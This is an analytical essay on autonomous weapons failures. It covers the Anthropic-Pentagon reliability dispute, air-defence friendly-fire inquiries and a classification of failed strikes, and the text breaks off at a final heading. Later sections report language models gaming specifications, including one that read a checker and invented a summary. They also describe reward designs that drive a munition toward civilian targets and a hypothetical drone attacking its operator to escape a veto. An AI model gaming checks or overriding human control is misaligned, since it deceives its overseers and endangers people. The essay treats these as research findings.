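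Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected on 26 February that the most advanced AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Amodei did not reject such weapons in principle, writing that they might prove critical to national defence. The company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

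The Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and asked for access to the model for all lawful purposes. His statement concerned the department's plans and its right to decide, and did not contradict Amodei's claim about the technology. An official could believe current models are too unreliable for such weapons and still think the government, rather than a company, should decide whether to use them that way.

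Neither side's public case on reliability went into much detail. "Not reliable enough" is hard to assess without a task, a place and an error rate. Checking whether a radar in an empty desert matches a photograph is much easier than directing a swarm near a town. Anthropic's claim was also about the models of February 2026, and newer ones need a fresh assessment. Still, a maker that has studied how its model fails has evidence that a customer may lack. General success at writing or programming is weak evidence of how often a model would confuse a launcher with an excavator.

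The Pentagon could argue that elected governments decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier with a veto might use it during a war. It could add that a contract permitting "any lawful use" does not let anyone field an untested weapon, because the directive's tests and reviews still apply. Anthropic could reply that manufacturers routinely restrict uses their products are unfit for, and that a weapon can be unreliable even when its use is not clearly illegal. This reply is stronger while the directive is under revision, because nobody outside the Pentagon can be sure which tests it will require.

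The June memorandum supported the government's position on who decides which uses are permitted. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. But it requires the systems to be reliable, so an official who overrules a supplier's doubts still needs evidence that the model is good enough for the job.

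The table compares the national approaches. Only the American one combines a general definition of failure with a named official who can grant exceptions.

| State | Who defines failure? | Whose intention or expectation counts? | Who may approve exceptions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The Department of Defense, in a glossary that covers human error and enemy action as well as malfunctions | Commanders or operators | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need |
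| China | No general definition in the 2022 paper, which lists features of unacceptable weapons | "Human" expectations, without naming anyone | Not stated |
| France | No general definition in the 2021 opinion, which rules out weapons that can rewrite their own limits | The military command that sets the limits | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | No general definition in the 2022 policy | The people who supervise the weapon or set its parameters | Not stated |
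| Australia | No single definition in the 2019 paper; people check the weapon at each stage of its life | Designers, reviewers and commanders, each at their own stage | Not stated |
| Ukraine and Russia | No known published definition for these drones | In practice, the pilot who marks the target | Not publicly known |

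## Were the weapons malfunctioning in known incidents?

The most thorough public inquiries into weapons that struck the wrong target mostly concern air defence, where software tracks and classifies objects and a person usually decides whether to fire. Used this way, these systems aren't autonomous weapons, but investigators still had to work out whether a part had broken, the design was poor, or people had misread a working machine. The evidence about weapons that may have chosen their own targets is more recent, and there is much less of it.

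### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks flying objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but had no assigned role against aircraft.

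Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

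The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many factors that contributed to the loss, but a broken Patriot is not among them. The Tornado's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. This was a specification error, since the computer correctly applied a bad description of the target.

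One part on the aircraft had failed. The Tornado's IFF probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, and a reply from it would have prevented the shootdown. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relayed messages through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

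The crew followed their rules of engagement, which the board also criticised. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been an anti-radiation missile.

On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's unclassified summary doesn't explain why, and says investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. It criticises the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and the weak data links between air-defence systems.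 It also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war allied aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

By the panel's figures, there were two shootdowns in about 41,000 allied sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But the Patriots engaged only nine threatening ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft were two of these 11 targets, or 18%. The hypothetical air-defence hunter had the same problem on farmland, where lookalikes far outnumbered launchers.

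Experts disagreed about the cause. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suspected a problem with how Patriot interpreted IFF signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He argued that the system had no reason to fire at any aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was grounded. The British inquiry makes his explanation unlikely for the Tornado, because the aircraft's own IFF had a fault and the Patriot crew thought they were firing at a missile. His explanation might still fit the F/A-18. An army briefing put more weight on training. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The US Army later said that it had improved the hardware, software and tactics,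 which suggests that it didn't blame any one of them alone.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis is a combat system that connects a warship's radar, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner stayed in its air corridor, climbed steadily and transmitted the code the control tower had assigned it. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

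The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the crew came to believe they were under attack. About three minutes into the flight, an operator picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at Bandar Abbas, and its range setting didn't follow the airliner unless somebody moved it by hand. The airliner didn't respond to the ship's repeated warnings.

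Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that crew member's console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him.

Investigators know this because Aegis recorded its data on tape. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, and the ship repeated it to headquarters afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor. That account might well have gone uncorrected without the tapes.

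Crowe's review of the inquiry concluded that Aegis had not malfunctioned and had "performed as designed". Its sensor data were accurate, and nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But the captain's large screens couldn't display altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. In testing terms, Aegis had passed verification, but the inquiry exposed a weakness in validation, which checks whether a design suits its job.

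Crowe and General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed that the captain had acted reasonably on what he knew, but disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending had mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the adviser who passed it on. Crowe doubted that it had determined the captain's decision, because the ship was already in a battle, the aircraft was closing and its crew hadn't answered. The defense secretary ordered the censure withdrawn. The tapes can't resolve this disagreement, because they don't show what the captain would have done if he had heard that the aircraft was climbing.

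The captain intended to stop an attacking fighter, and the strike did not do that. Whether it also broke the law depends largely on whether the crew did everything feasible to verify the target, and checking a console was surely feasible. Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, while the original investigation had said only that Iran shared responsibility. The United States later paid $61.8 million in compensation without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault.

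### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet and fell into the sea, and nobody died. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired several anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more of them.

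This time, equipment on the ship had failed. Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's IFF was failing intermittently, and the people on watch didn't know. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that someone aboard a jet radioed for the ship to stop shooting, but almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave the order to cease fire.

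The navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The investigators nevertheless called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They thought he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of practice. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew hadn't followed procedures that would have prevented the shooting.

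A finding of malfunction doesn't settle who is to blame. Reviewers excused the captain in the 1988 incident although the machine worked, and investigators blamed the captain in the 2024 incident although the machine had faults. Both verdicts make sense, because a crew can make an understandable mistake with working equipment and a captain can be careless about equipment that keeps breaking down.

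### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

The case closest to a simple mechanical malfunction happened during a training exercise in South Africa on 12 October 2007. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, set 20 metres apart in a row at the Lohatla training centre, were firing at ground targets. The guns had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within safe boundaries, but the crews were using manual mode that day and had to clamp the barrels in position.

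The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed, it swung to the left and fired along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. Defence minister Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds, at most about a quarter of that rate.

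A military board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again.

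The gun clearly departed from its specification, but the ten damaged guns suggest more than bad luck. About 21% of the guns were affected, so the army could have expected trouble if anyone had inspected them all. Investigators who examine only the weapon that killed someone may find a broken part and miss a fault in the whole type.

The board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence engineer, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested the gun had no end-stops, which are physical barriers that would have cut its power and kept it from swinging outside its firing arc. He also told ITWeb that he had seen such a gun go out of control several times in trials. If he was right, the deaths resulted from a missing safeguard against a known hazard as well as from a broken pin. Outsiders can't easily check this because the military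 withheld the full report as sensitive, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

The Lohatla incident is weak evidence about killer robots, though it often comes up in discussions of them. The gun was in manual mode. No target profile matched the soldiers, and the gun didn't select them as targets. Its barrels happened to be pointing toward them when it fired.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

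The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, may have selected targets by itself in Libya in 2020, but nobody has published enough evidence to show that it did.

Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) made the claim in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, submitted to the UN Security Council. They write that government-aligned forces used remotely piloted combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 to pursue convoys and retreating fighters. They add that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

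This passage doesn't establish that the Kargu-2s were operating without a link during any particular attack, and it doesn't attribute any particular death to them, though many journalists took it to mean that a robot had hunted down people on its own. The panel mentions "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but it seems to be describing losses of Russian-made Pantsir air-defence systems. The government's side was also using howitzers and rockets, so a death on the road could have had several causes.

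The Verge quoted two researchers who read the passage differently, in an article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work that way but said we don't necessarily know whether it did. McDonald's reading is safer, because the crew may not have selected an autonomous mode even if the drone had one. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet STM had advertised machine learning for responding to vehicles and people. Both statements could be true if the software follows a target that an operator has already chosen.

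Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside in either mode. Investigators would need its logs to learn which mode the crew had selected, when the last command arrived and what the camera recorded before the dive. They would also need the crew's orders to judge whether the drone had hit what its commander wanted. The fighters' retreat wouldn't by itself make a strike unlawful, because retreating isn't surrendering. Without the logs and orders, nobody can say whether any Kargu-2 in Libya failed any of the four standards.

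### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) relays the New York Times' account, which drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says the drone was heading for propane tanks but hit a wall and exploded.

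Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that forensic teams found a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. The missing antenna is the stronger evidence, because a computer could just help a pilot to steer, whereas a drone without a radio can't receive a pilot's commands. But it could still fly to fixed coordinates without recognising anything. Staples also reports that the drone's makers had trained it to identify propane tanks. The recognition software, if investigators recovered it, would be good evidence that the drone picked out the tanks itself. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the threat from Russian drones, but its teams had wreckage, which the published account of Libya lacks.

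The crew sent the drone to this particular petrol station, and the drone's software apparently chose what to hit there. The drone would probably be autonomous under the Geneva chair's understanding, but an American official might call it semi-autonomous, arguing that an operator had selected the tanks at the station as a specific group.

A malfunction, such as a navigation fault, could have caused the collision, or the designers might never have given the drone a way to avoid walls. Either would explain why it missed the tanks. But if it had worked perfectly, it would have detonated beside propane tanks at a city petrol station, perhaps killing more people. The attack was probably unlawful unless the station was a military objective, and even then the expected civilian deaths may have been excessive. The decision to send the drone there matters much more to the legal case than any technical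 fault.

### How far do the cases support a pattern?

The table applies the four standards to the published evidence. For friendly fire, "not the main issue" means the law on attacks mainly concerns violence against an adversary.

| Incident | Deaths | Specification | Approved use | Commander's intention | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot and Tornado | 2 | Met, but the target criteria were too broad | Met; the crew followed the rules of engagement | Missed | Not the main issue |
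| Patriot and F/A-18 | 1 | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Not the main issue |
| Vincennes | 290 | Met, according to the official review | Apparently met | Missed | Disputed |
| Gettysburg | 0 | Missed; IFF and software faults | Unclear; the crew broke procedures | Missed | Not the main issue |
| Lohatla | 9 | Missed; a mechanical part broke | Disputed, because of the end-stops | Missed | Rules on attacks don't apply to an exercise |
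| Kargu-2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Molniya | 3 | Unclear | No published approval | Missed the tanks | Probably missed |

Malfunctions in the narrow sense contributed to some of these incidents, but a broken weapon is the main official explanation only at Lohatla. In the air-defence cases with detailed accounts, the crews misidentified their target, had little time, and relied on information that they could not or did not check independently. The Tornado's silent IFF was dangerous because the criteria were broad and the battery was cut off from other units. If the inquiry had looked only at the faulty transponder, those two problems would have remained a danger to other aircraft.

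The cases don't show that removing people would make such weapons safer. Software working directly from the Vincennes's radar data wouldn't have reported a descent that wasn't happening, but it might still have fired at an aircraft that didn't respond to warnings. In the Tornado case, the computer made the mistake and the crew accepted it, so a fully automatic Patriot would probably have fired too. A crew with better information and training in spotting false alarms would have had a better chance of saving the aircraft.

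Seven incidents are far too few to estimate how often weapons malfunction, and they aren't a random sample. Armed forces have strong reasons to investigate when they kill their own troops or shoot down an airliner, and they can usually obtain the data. A strike on a farmer behind enemy lines may never be investigated. The institutions that owned the weapons also conducted most of the inquiries into these seven incidents, and the public versions of several are incomplete. The United States classified the full Defense Science Board report and redacted parts of the Gettysburg investigation.

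*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December. Two days after the F-16 crash, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term could cover a computer with bad criteria, a crew that misread a screen or a missile with a broken seeker, so it does not show which of these brought down the F-16. The military is still investigating.

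## Which failures are alignment failures, and which lethal acts are intended?

An army that wants to prevent the next case of "Incorrect Targeting" has to distinguish a broken seeker from a badly written target profile, because replacing the seeker will not fix the profile. It also has to recognise strikes that went as someone intended, including unlawful ones.

### Seven classes of strike

Most strikes that go wrong fit at least one of seven classes. The table shows how each class typically compares with the four standards. "Depends" means the legal answer depends on what the commander could foresee and which precautions were feasible.

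| Class | Specification | Approved use | Commander's intention | Law on attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component malfunction | Missed | Met | Missed | Depends |
| Error within the accepted rate | Met | Met | Missed | Depends |
| Use outside the envelope | Met | Missed | Met or missed | Depends |
| Enemy deception | Met | Met | Missed | Depends |
| Specification error | Met | Met | Missed | Depends |
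| Learned behaviour that departs from the intended objective | Met | Met | Missed | Depends |
| Intended but unlawful use | Met | Met or missed | Met | Missed |

In cases of accepted error, deception, specification error and learned departure, the weapon met its specification and the commander used it as approved, but it hit something nobody wanted to hit. Investigators can't tell these classes apart by the standards alone, so they also need to know the cause.

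Learned departures are the clearest examples of alignment failure, in which a system competently pursues something its designers or users didn't intend. Only some specification errors belong in this category. If engineers set a heat threshold too low, the air-defence hunter will accept vehicles that have stood in the sun as targets, and calling this a wrong number is more informative than calling it misalignment. But if engineers reward a learning program for the wrong thing, and it finds a way to score well that they would have rejected, AI researchers do call that an alignment failure, because the training process exploited a gap in the instructions while searching for high scores.

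### Questions for sorting a strike

Investigators can ask seven questions in order. The first "yes" determines the main class, but they should ask all seven because a strike can belong to several classes.

1. Did the commander or operator mean to strike this object, knowing what it was and roughly what else the strike would destroy? If so, the act was intended, and what remains is whether it was lawful.
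2. Did a part or a piece of code depart from the specification? If so, there was a component malfunction.
3. Had the enemy arranged the scene to mislead the weapon? If so, it was deception.
4. Was the weapon outside the conditions that people had tested, approved or authorised? If so, it was outside its envelope.
5. Did the written instructions, including any reward used in training, favour this strike? If so, there was a specification error.
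6. Did the software respond to something other than what its makers wanted it to learn? If so, there was a learned departure.
7. Was the error of a kind the reviewer had accepted, and no more frequent than expected? If so, it was an accepted error.

If every answer is "no", the honest label is "unexplained".

Intention comes first because a long technical inquiry can draw attention away from a commander's decision. Deception comes before the envelope because a new decoy nearly always creates untested conditions. If the envelope were checked first, the army would record successful enemy tricks as its own misuse.

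Accepted error comes last because an average error rate can hide a specific cause. The hunter mistakes 2% of excavators for launchers. That rate could be the same everywhere, or it could be 40% in one kind of scene that makes up 5% of the test pictures and zero elsewhere. In the second case, if the army moves to a region where half the scenes are of that kind, the overall rate rises to 20%. An investigator who stopped at "within the accepted rate" would miss that the errors all come from one kind of scene.

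Answering questions 2 and 6 requires the weapon's recordings. Investigators can first compare the recorded sensor readings with other evidence about the scene, which may expose a broken sensor. They can then run the recording through a copy of the software they know to be sound. If the copy rejects the vehicle, the original's computer or code was probably faulty. If the copy also accepts it, they can edit the picture one feature at a time, for example by putting the same vehicle in a different field, to find out which feature triggers the dive.

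The next table applies the questions to seven hypothetical flights of the hunter.

| Flight | First "yes" | Class | Alignment failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The heat sensor reads a cold engine as warm, and the hunter destroys a parked excavator | 2 | Component malfunction | No |
| The hunter destroys a working excavator on farmland in autumn; its errors stay at about 2%, spread evenly across scenes | 7 | Error within the accepted rate | No |
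| The commander launches over snow, and the hunter destroys a snowplough | 4 | Use outside the envelope | No, on this evidence |
| The enemy puts a launcher-shaped frame and a heater on an old tractor, and the hunter destroys it | 3 | Enemy deception | No |
| The engineers labelled every vehicle on the launcher's chassis as a target, and the hunter destroys a fire engine built on one | 5 | Specification error | Only in a broad sense |
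| The classifier learned to look for the churned mud around launchers, and the hunter destroys a tractor in a muddy yard | 6 | Learned departure | Yes |
| The commander sees a launcher parked against an occupied block of flats and sends the hunter anyway | 1 | Intended, and unlawful if the expected deaths were excessive | No |

The launch against the block of flats also violates the hunter's approval, which rules out areas with civilians, so the answer to question 4 is "yes". The wrecked tractor in the muddy yard would look much like the wrecked excavators, so nobody could classify those strikes from photographs of the damage.

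### Specification gaming

Researchers call it specification gaming when an AI system scores well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that allowed it. In one, a language model had to complete a set of tasks and save its answers to a file. One task was to summarise an article, but the file that should have contained the task was empty. According to the instructions, a loose automatic check would look only for an answer to every task in the right format. One model read the checking program, found that it ignored content, and invented a summary of the missing article.

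Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit particular features of the task substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

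A weapon could have the same problem if its makers rewarded kills and undervalued restraint. Suppose engineers train the hunter's decision software in a simulator. They give it 10 points for destroying a launcher, take away 1 point for destroying a civilian vehicle, and give nothing for landing without a strike. If a vehicle has probability *p* of being a launcher, a dive earns 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1 points on average. In the last minute of the search, when there will be no better chance, diving scores higher on average than landing whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the software would learn to attack vehicles that are very probably civilian.

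This fault might not appear early in a flight. With an hour left, if continuing the search is worth 5 points on average, diving has the higher expected score only when 11*p* − 1 is more than 5, so *p* must be above about 55%. Engineers who tested the first hour would see much more restraint than those who tested the last minute. To keep the munition from ever diving on anything less than 95% certain to be a launcher, they would have to raise the penalty for a civilian vehicle from 1 point to 190.

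A milder example of winning without restraint comes from a 2020 DARPA contest in which AI systems flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winner then beat a human pilot five times out of five. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it flew straight at its opponents while firing, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally keep pilots at least 500 feet apart, partly because a jet that destroys another at close range may fly into the debris. The Center's article doesn't describe how the developers rewarded the system, so we can't tell whether it gamed its reward, and the developers may have welcomed the tactic.

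A better-known story is a thought experiment. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described an AI drone that had to destroy missile sites but needed a human operator's approval for each attack. In his account, the drone attacked the operator for withholding approval. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone 'Attacked' Operator* reports Hamilton's later statement that he "mis-spoke" and that the scenario came from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, according to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. The story illustrates how a reward for destroying sites could conflict with a human veto, but it isn't evidence of how any real drone behaves.

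### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same points as getting the coin in training, and the program had learned to go right.

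The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the character would fall into a pit or get stuck. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Software that recognises vehicles in radar images can learn to rely on the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used MSTAR, a standard public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image and trained a classifier on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still identified the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On a newer collection with 40 civilian types, a similar classifier scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing. Researchers have known about this weakness in MSTAR for about 20 years, and *Discovering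 and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes it to a correlation between vehicles and their backgrounds in the data.

High scores on the background alone show only that the clue is available. A further test by Shaya suggests that classifiers also use it when given the whole image. Shaya trained a classifier on simple scenes and tested it on cluttered new ones, and its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A classifier given only the vehicle reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had lowered the first classifier's accuracy. A larger model, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, recognised vehicles about as well as the first classifier in ordinary tests but scored 4 to 6 points higher on the background alone, a difference that the ordinary scores did not reveal.

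A hypothetical version of the hunter could fail this way. Suppose engineers photograph every launcher on a muddy army range and every excavator on a clean concrete yard. The classifier can then get a nearly perfect score by checking for mud, even on held-out pictures, because those come from the same two places. The army sends the hunter to farmland after rain, and it dives on tractors. By analogy with CoinRun, engineers should photograph some launchers on concrete and some excavators in mud, though 2% of the pictures might not be enough. A weapons reviewer could also ask how the classifier labels pictures with the launcher cut out. If it still labels them as launchers, it is relying on something other than the launcher itself.

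The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) covers any kind of machine learning, provided that the system can still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. The muddy hunter meets that condition if it can find launchers on farmland and hits tractors because it targets mud. One can object that a classifier has no goals, so this is just poor recognition. Langosco and colleagues accept that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in software that only sorts images. Shaya's study includes an example closer to plain lost capability, since accuracy also fell by 15 to 20 points for each 15-degree gap between the radar's downward angles in training and testing. But the hunter as a whole attacks the wrong vehicles while still searching, aiming and diving as well as before.

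### Does the category add anything?

International humanitarian law can apparently do without the distinction between intended behaviour and malfunction. The legal test is what the attacker could foresee and what precautions were feasible, whatever the weapon was "trying" to do. The ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike before activation, which includes the destruction of a tractor, whether mud or a loose wire causes it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that oversight must rest on "technical behavior—not system intent".

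Existing rules are also broad enough to cover alignment failures without naming them. The American definition of failure includes any inability to perform as intended. One of the Department of Defense's principles for AI requires the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior", whatever the cause. A separate label for alignment failures might do harm if a manufacturer used it to present a careless choice of training photographs as a poorly understood problem in machine learning.

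The category of alignment failure is useful mainly for deciding what to do after the strike. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a normal improvement can make an alignment failure worse, because a more capable system may pursue the wrong goal more effectively. If a better engine lets the muddy hunter search twice as much ground, it will find more tractors, whereas the same engine would do no such harm in a hunter that recognised launchers correctly.

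Alignment failures can also pass the usual checks. An inspector can test the muddy hunter's camera, heat sensor, timer and radio, and find nothing wrong. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, contrasts learned software with older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, whose fixed rules let engineers trace why an input led to a given output. Learned software can give confident wrong answers in a new region without any of the warning signs operators know. The contrast is fair on traceability, but the Patriot that shot down the Tornado was also working properly and gave its crew no useful warning.

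A failure may go on for longer before anyone stops it if the weapon appears to be working properly. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a human operator can correct it. Suppose an army launches 50 hunting munitions a day and a fault sends one in ten of them at tractors. If the faulty munitions crash before reaching the tractors, the crews will notice within a day, after about five cases. If they fly perfectly and the wrecks lie behind enemy lines, the crews might take ten days to notice, by which time the munitions will have destroyed about 50 tractors.

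### The same fault in every copy

Even when several guns have worn pins, each pin fails separately. But every hunter carries the same classifier, so if it favours mud in one hunter, it does so in all of them. Most reliability figures assume independent errors, and a shared classifier violates that assumption. Small Wars Journal contrasts the 2003 Tornado shootdown, which it attributes to a failure in a single battery's identification system, with a future in which a fault would exist in every unit running the same AI model. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because the overly broad criteria that the Tornado met covered missiles worldwide and were presumably not unique to one battery.

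Ordinary software can also fail on every machine at once. CNAS gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. No AI was involved, so a shared fault is a reason to worry about software in general and doesn't prove that an alignment failure has occurred. The F-22 shutdown was immediately obvious, however, while an alignment failure may go unnoticed.

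One precaution is to add a second classifier from another company and let the hunter dive only when both accept the target. If each accepts 2% of excavators and their errors are independent, both will accept only 0.04%. But if the second accepts half of the excavators that fool the first, both will accept 1%, which is 25 times as many.

Research on other kinds of software suggests that separately built programs often do share errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.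 *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different companies also choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. None of these results is about target recognition, but two companies that train classifiers on the same public radar images could easily end up with the same bias toward certain patches of ground.

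The theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) suggests that, where a joint failure would be catastrophic, it may be better to train systems on separate parts of the data than to make one system as accurate as possible. This would help the hunter only if the parts really differed, because two classifiers trained on separate sets of photographs from the same muddy range would learn the same thing.

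The shared fault is easier to investigate than a broken part, because engineers who reproduce the attraction to mud in one copy of the software know that every copy has it. The army can then ground the hunters or keep them away from mud the same day, though either decision may be hard in wartime because the enemy will keep fighting during the retraining. When a part breaks on a single hunter, the army learns little about the others until it inspects them.

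The category also matters to the law, because once an army has reproduced the fault, the next strike on a tractor in mud is foreseeable. Some learned faults may be foreseeable even earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 simple programs to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. For each program, a single ranking of the objects predicted its more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held back from the analysis. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from an early stage of training survived a later one. The researchers could predict much of this from the training history alone. Mazes are far simpler than farmland, but a manufacturer who knows that all the launchers in its training data stood in mud can't plausibly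 claim that the fault was unforeseeable.

A lawyer can judge a strike without asking whether an alignment failure caused it, but an engineer needs to know this to decide whether to replace a part, rewrite a profile or withdraw every copy. The engineer's findings then affect what the next commander ought to know.

### Working software outside its intended setting

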